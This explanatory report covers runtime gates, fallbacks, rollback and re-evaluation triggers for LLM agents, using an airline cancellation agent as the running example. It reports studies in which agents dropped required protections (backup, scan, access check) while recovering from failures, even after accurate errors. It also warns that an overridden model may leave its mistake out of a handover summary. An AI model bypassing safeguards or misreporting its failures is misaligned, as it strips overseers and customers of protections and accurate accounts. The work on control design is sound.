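A company can't repeat its whole evaluation after every change, but it can decide in advance which changes require it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new version of the model, the company suspend the agent, discard the monitor's old baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) instead recommends that the company define unacceptable failures, run tests for each category of risk several times and review an update before adopting it. This is less disruptive, but the company must be able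 to control when the update arrives.

Model releases should not be the only trigger for re-evaluation. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation.

For the airline, a reasonable set of triggers might be:

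| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A listed component's hash has changed | Review the edit, and rerun the stored tests if it could affect behaviour |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or permission | Evaluate the agent with the gate on before releasing the change |
| The airline changes its policy | Update the agent's instructions, the gate and the answer keys together, then retest |
| The gate's model, prompt or rules change | Rerun the gate on labelled traces, then with the agent |
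| The violation rate triggers an alarm, or a new type of request appears | Audit a sample of conversations and add test cases |
| The agent commits a serious violation | Disable the tool involved until the airline understands the cause |

*RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that nobody has tuned the agent to.

The European Union's AI Act sets such a trigger in law for high-risk systems. After a "substantial modification", the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented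 do not count. The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which it calls post-market monitoring.

As adopted in 2024, the Act's rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company therefore has to check the current version of the Act for the dates that apply to it.

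In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Under guidance that the FDA first finalised in December 2024, a plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing submission, as long as it follows the plan.

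The FDA and the EU both reward developers for anticipating changes. An FDA plan sets the tests for a particular change before anyone makes it, while the EU's monitoring duty can also uncover changes nobody planned, such as a shift in users' requests. Neither approach handles an unannounced update to a hosted model well. A device manufacturer could not have described the update in its plan, and an EU provider would have to test the updated system to find out whether it still complied.

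An airline could adopt both ideas for its cancellation agent, even though the agent is not a medical device and is probably not a high-risk system under the EU Act. For example, the agent's certificate could allow a newer model if the old and new versions each complete 1,800 test conversations with the gate on, the new version commits no more violations than a limit set beforehand, and its safe success rate is no more than two percentage points below the old version's. If the new model fails, the airline keeps the old one for as long as the provider offers it.

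## What would count as a verified fallback for an LLM agent?

When a gate blocks an action, the system has to do something else, and whether the block protects anyone depends on that fallback. In the braking example, the fallback is to brake, and engineers have proved that braking works from every state the switch allows. Many gates for LLM agents return an error message and let the same model carry on. Yu and colleagues say it is an open question how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to these agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

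Wan and colleagues base the safety argument on the gate because models change too often to recertify the whole system each time. But if the fallback relies on the model, replacing the model changes the fallback too.

### Four conditions

A fallback is verified if someone has shown, for a stated model of the agent's tools and environment, that

1. it is safe from every state in which the gate can invoke it
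2. it is available in time
3. it does not depend on the model that the gate has overridden
4. it keeps the protections the task requires, such as an identity check.

The first condition also constrains the gate. As with the recoverable region in Simplex, the gate must block any action that could lead to a state from which the fallback fails, even if the action itself breaks no rule. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' airline gate tests only whether the proposed call breaks a rule.

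Here is how the usual candidates do:

| Fallback | Safe from every state? | Available in time? | Independent of the model? | Keeps the protections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Only if a half-finished task can stay that way | Yes, unless a deadline is running | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse | As for doing nothing | As for doing nothing | Only if the refusal is a fixed text | Yes |
| Read-only mode | As for doing nothing | As for doing nothing | No, the model still talks to the customer | Only if lookups have their own access checks |
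| Fixed workflow | If engineers have checked every starting state | If the systems it calls are running | Yes | If engineers build them in |
| Hand over to a person | If the person has the means to repair the situation | Depends on the queue | Only if the case notes don't come from the model | If staff apply the same checks |
| Undo earlier steps | Only if every step has an undo that works | Only while the steps are reversible | If an ordinary program does it | If each undo is itself authorised |

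For reservation OBUT9V, doing nothing is enough, because the customer still has a ticket. Read-only mode is more helpful, because the agent can look up the rule and explain it, but it can still promise a refund that it has no way to issue.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses beyond allowing or denying a call: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back. Having more options helps, but each one still has to pass the same four tests, since a pause, for example, is no safer than doing nothing.

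### When stopping leaves the customer without a flight

Suppose a customer wants to replace a business-class ticket, which the policy allows them to cancel, with a new booking on a different flight. The agent cancels the old ticket, then tries to buy the new one with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The airline forbids this, so the gate blocks the purchase.

Both of the gate's decisions were correct, but the customer now has no flight. If the agent does nothing, refuses or switches to read-only mode, the customer still has no flight. Undoing the cancellation may not work either, because someone else may have bought the seat or the fare may have risen.

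As in the shield's rebooking game, the safe order is to reserve first and cancel second:

| After this step | What the customer has if the agent stops | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold a seat on the new flight | The old ticket and a temporary hold | Let the hold lapse |
| 2. Buy the new ticket | Both tickets | Cancel the new one within 24 hours |
| 3. Cancel the old ticket | The new ticket | None needed |

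There is a way out after step 2 because the airline lets anyone cancel an unflown booking within 24 hours of making it. Stopping there is safe only temporarily because the customer has paid for two tickets. If nobody finishes the rebooking in time, a simple scheduled program with no language model could cancel the new ticket before the 24 hours are up or the flight departs, whichever comes first. That program is a fixed workflow with one starting state, so engineers can check it thoroughly.

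A gate can test the order before anything happens if the agent has to submit its whole plan. The rule is

accept the plan if, after every possible outcome of every step, the fallback can still reach an acceptable end state in time

Here, an end state is acceptable if the customer holds exactly one of the two tickets. The plan that cancels the old ticket first fails this test at its first step, while the plan that reserves the new one first passes if the old ticket is eligible for cancellation. At this point, the gate can also apply its ordinary rules to the later steps, which would reveal the problem with the card while the customer still has a flight. The gate must still recheck each step just before that step runs.

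Tsai and Hariri's mission monitor for their simulated car applied a similar test. The rebooking plan is easier to test in one respect, because a program can go through all the cases. Each of the plan's three steps can succeed, fail or time out with an unknown result.

Recognising a rebooking is harder. If the gate blocked every cancellation until the customer had a replacement ticket, it would also block customers who only want to cancel, and the database doesn't show which customers those are. The airline could have the system ask a fixed question, "Do you need another flight?", before every cancellation. Anyone who answers yes would go to a single rebooking tool that runs the three steps in the safe order, so the agent couldn't choose the wrong order.

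### Sagas and the limits of undoing

Database designers met the problem of half-finished tasks long ago. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction that runs for a long time holds on to resources and delays shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which can interleave with other work. The designer pairs each completed step with a compensating transaction that undoes its effects. If T₁ to T₃ succeed and T₄ fails, the system runs

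C₃, then C₂, then C₁

A saga guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did. This is weaker than an ordinary transaction's guarantee, because other programs can see and use the results of each step before the saga finishes. According to arc42's *Saga Pattern*, audit records and any intermediate states that others have already observed remain after compensation.

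Sent messages are the clearest example. If an agent emails a customer's itinerary to the wrong address, it can send an apology, but the stranger has still read the itinerary. Some payments are easier to reverse than others. A merchant can usually refund a card payment, perhaps minus a fee, while recovering a bank transfer may require the recipient's cooperation. As the rebooking example shows, buying a ticket again only approximately reverses cancelling it.

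arc42 therefore sorts a saga's steps by what can happen after them. Some have a compensating action. One, the pivot, commits the saga to going forwards. The steps after the pivot must be ones that will succeed eventually if the system keeps retrying. In the safe rebooking plan, the hold and the purchase have compensating actions, cancelling the old ticket is the pivot, and sending a confirmation comes last. The agent that stranded its customer started with the pivot and followed it with a purchase that could fail.

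*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks whether a tool call can be undone before allowing it to change data. A program searches a handwritten list of relationships between tools for a sequence that would reverse the call. It blocks the call if it finds none or if the least reversible step scores below 0.80. In τ²-bench's airline domain, the gate often blocked cancellations and flight changes because the list contained no way to reverse them.

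With the gate, average airline task scores rose for four of the six models tested, for example from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3 8B, but fell for the two that had done best without it. A version that refused nearly every change to the data gained about as much as the full one, so the search for an inverse may have contributed little. The gate also never runs the sequence it finds, so finding one doesn't prove that the undo would work. Blocking every irreversible call is too strict for an airline, since many customers are entitled to an irreversible cancellation. The rebooking test requires only a safe way out, which doesn't have to restore the original state.

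### Undoing and retrying outside the model

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, took the saga's bookkeeping away from the agent. A separate program logs every tool call and takes over when one fails:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If that fails too, it goes back through the log and runs a compensating call for each completed step, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`.
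4. It tells the agent what it has done, and the agent continues from there.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, agents with RAC succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for a plain agent, but success includes declining a task without leaving side effects. Agents with RAC fully completed 81% of the tasks, according to the researchers' logs.

A harder test is closer to the rebooking problem. The agent had to book flights for three people and then, when the third booking inevitably failed, cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left a clean state in two of three attempts, while plain agents never did, with or without instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three attempts, and Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination was the cause. Three attempts are too few to estimate the true rate reliably, but even one failure shows that RAC isn't a fallback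 that works from every state.

RAC also relied on a language model to choose the compensating calls in most of the experiments, although developers can specify them. If RAC finds no compensating call, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. So if an agent cancels the old ticket first, and nobody has paired `cancel_reservation` with a tool that reverses it, the rollback may not undo the cancellation, which could leave the customer without a ticket.

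Perera and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that raising an error for every tool without an inverse would disrupt harmless operations such as printing. That's a fair objection to raising errors everywhere, but an airline with six tools that write to its database can classify each one by hand. The gate could then block any unclassified write.

Before undoing or repeating a step, the system must know whether the step happened. A booking request can time out after the server has made the booking. The agent receives an error, tries again and books twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a wrapper around each tool that checks the outcome before any retry:

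- If the change is there, the wrapper reports success.
- If the change is missing, it repeats the call.
- If it can't tell, it waits and checks again.

Each call also carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. The researchers tested this in a simulator, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the results were:

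| Task | Duplicate actions, plain retry | Duplicate actions, check first | Success, plain retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send one welcome message | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first is clearly better, but a fifth of the runs still repeated an action. In a separate comparison on the first task, a wrapper that checked but never retried did slightly better than one that checked and retried (duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%, and success in 80% against 72%). The gap is small enough to be chance, but if a duplicate is costly, as with a payment, checking and then stopping looks like the better default. The tests covered only two workflows, with checks hand-written by the researchers for each.

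*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes its request afresh each time, so a retry may differ from the original and its idempotency key may not match. In Mansoor and colleagues' design, the key depends partly on the contents of the call, so a reworded welcome message would get a new key. A fallback can avoid this by resending the stored call instead of asking the model for another one.

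Restarting the agent from an earlier point is easy to build, but it may not fix the failure. In the same study of long tasks, an LLM annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Almost none of those runs changed an outside system, but when a run does, for example by cancelling a ticket, restoring the agent's memory doesn't undo the change.

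### Losing a protection on the way to recovery

An agent can also recover from a failure by completing the task in an unsafe way. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks with a required protection: back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. In 41 of the 249 runs where failures affected the protective tool, the agent acted without the protection. It did the same in 9 of the 247 runs where failures occurred at random points. The agent still finished the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that scored only the result would have passed those 39.

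Agents also acted without a required protection in 84 of 251 runs in which nothing failed. In a follow-up experiment, agents in 68 runs continued with an unprotected operation after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing. This result is a strong reason for the third condition, because a model may choose an unsafe alternative even after receiving an accurate error message.

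Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS that attaches each protection to the effect it guards, whichever tools the agent uses to produce that effect. A file may leave the company only if a valid scan covers its exact current contents and the authorisation covers its destination. If the usual scanner is down, the agent may use another, but a failed scan does not count, and any later edit to the file invalidates earlier scans.

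The agent can submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS tests on an isolated copy. A plan that copies a file before editing it passes because the original survives, while a plan that edits the file first fails, even though both use the same two tools. ARGUS checks the requirements again immediately before each real effect.

A separate experiment with four models compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance about what was missing and how to provide it. All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs with it. The guidance affected how many tasks the agents finished when the protective tool failed:

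| Model | Finished safely, blocking alone | Finished safely, blocking with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

Agents had the same recovery tools in every setting, so the difference in results came from the guidance. It helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost as well without it. As in the earlier experiments on blocked agents, a gate can stop every violation while agents still leave most of the work undone.

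Authorisation can also expire during a recovery. In scripted tests, a version of ARGUS that rechecked authorisation at the moment of action rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authorisation, while a version without that check rejected none. The airline's scheduled program needs the same check so that it doesn't cancel the new flight 23 hours later if the customer has since called and asked to keep it.

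The zero in 576 runs is weaker evidence than it seems. Ma and colleagues say that a gate covering every relevant operation should produce this result, and that it isn't evidence of completeness in production. The guarantee holds only if every sensitive operation goes through ARGUS, the checks are correct, and nothing changes between the check and the action. It does not extend to arbitrary writes to outside systems.

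### How long does a handover take?

When nothing else works, the airline can hand the customer to a person, who may find a seat on another flight or waive a fee. The main weakness of this fallback is that it can be slow. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models human reviewers as a group working through one shared queue, where each case takes staff time and incurs a delay penalty that rises as the queue grows. The paper doesn't study airlines, but its queue model is easy to apply to one.

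Suppose the agent has 600 conversations an hour and ten members of staff each need ten minutes per case on average, so together they can handle 60 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random, the waits are roughly:

| Conversations handed over | Cases an hour | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 48 | 2 minutes | 2% |
| 9.5% | 57 | 17 minutes | 39% |
| 12% | 72 | Keeps rising, as the line grows by 12 cases an hour | Eventually almost all |

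If a seat hold lasts 15 minutes, handover is a reasonable fallback in the first row but a poor one in the second, even though the agent's handover rate is only 1.5 percentage points higher. A storm or a slightly stricter gate could cause that increase. Either would affect many customers at once, when staff are least able to help them.

Delay also affects review quality. In the theoretical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the best response to scarce reviewer attention is to let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and to spend less effort on the riskier work that reviewers still examine. That may be sensible for draft reports, but it doesn't work as a fallback for a hard rule, because a forbidden cancellation is still forbidden when staff are busy.

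The agent is also a poor judge of when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice as a comparison of costs. If a mistake costs $200 and a person's time costs $8, the agent should hand the case to a person whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 4%. This requires a good estimate of that chance, but the study found that language models were miscalibrated and inconsistent about when to escalate. An agent that estimates its risk at 2% when it is really 10% will keep cases with an expected loss of $20 to save $8. The gate should therefore trigger the handover for actions that matter.

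Because a person may not answer in time, the system needs a safe default. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a member of staff a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers within a set time. Leaving an order open is usually a better default than cancelling it, since someone can still cancel it later. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) ties the permitted response time to the period in which the action can still be reversed. For the rebooking agent, a person therefore has up to 24 hours to respond to a handover after step 2, but a handover after a premature cancellation has no safe default.

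The person who takes over also needs accurate information. *CHAP*'s handoff between staff includes the current status, the next action, the obstacles and the applicable policy constraints. If the overridden model writes this summary, it may leave out the mistake that caused the handover. In the study of long tasks, 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The airline should therefore take the bookings, payments and blocked calls from its database and the gate's log.

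### Where a verified fallback is realistic

None of the 2026 agent systems above has a proof that its fallback is safe from every state in which it might start. The saga guarantee assumes that compensating transactions exist and work. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on violations for a system that already has a certified fallback, but their theorem doesn't supply one. Tallam argues from the structure of the six-response design that it is correct, but gives no formal proof. The evidence for RAC, verify-before-retry and ARGUS comes only from tests, mostly in simulated environments. There is also little research on the topic. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it or recovering from errors, and they call rollback the rarest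 capability.

Engineering fields are furthest ahead on verified fallbacks because they had trusted programs before language models. *GURU* (2026) describes a design for critical engineering and operations in which learned agents make proposals and a rules engine decides whether to hand control to a verified tier. That tier may be a validated solver, a program that calculates orbits, or an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. Engineers have already applied this kind of runtime assurance to flight control and spacecraft. In these fields, they can use physics to model the environment and check the fallback against that model.

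Narrow business workflows are the next most promising. Rebooking has few states, and the database shows most of them. The airline also controls its own tools, so it can add a hold, combine two writes into one transaction, or make the booking system refuse a cancellation until the new ticket exists. A team could check every state of the workflow, with the scheduled program as the fallback and human staff to improve on the outcome when they have time. The proof would cover the ticket and the payment, but not what the agent tells the customer.

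For an agent with an open-ended set of actions, such as one that sends emails or runs arbitrary commands, nobody can list all the states from which the fallback has to work. The company can still postpone irreversible actions by having a coding agent work on an isolated copy of the files and an email agent save drafts. Until someone merges the code or sends the email, the fallback is to discard the copy or draft, which is safe as long as the agent has no other route to the outside world. After that, the company relies on whoever approved the merge or the email.
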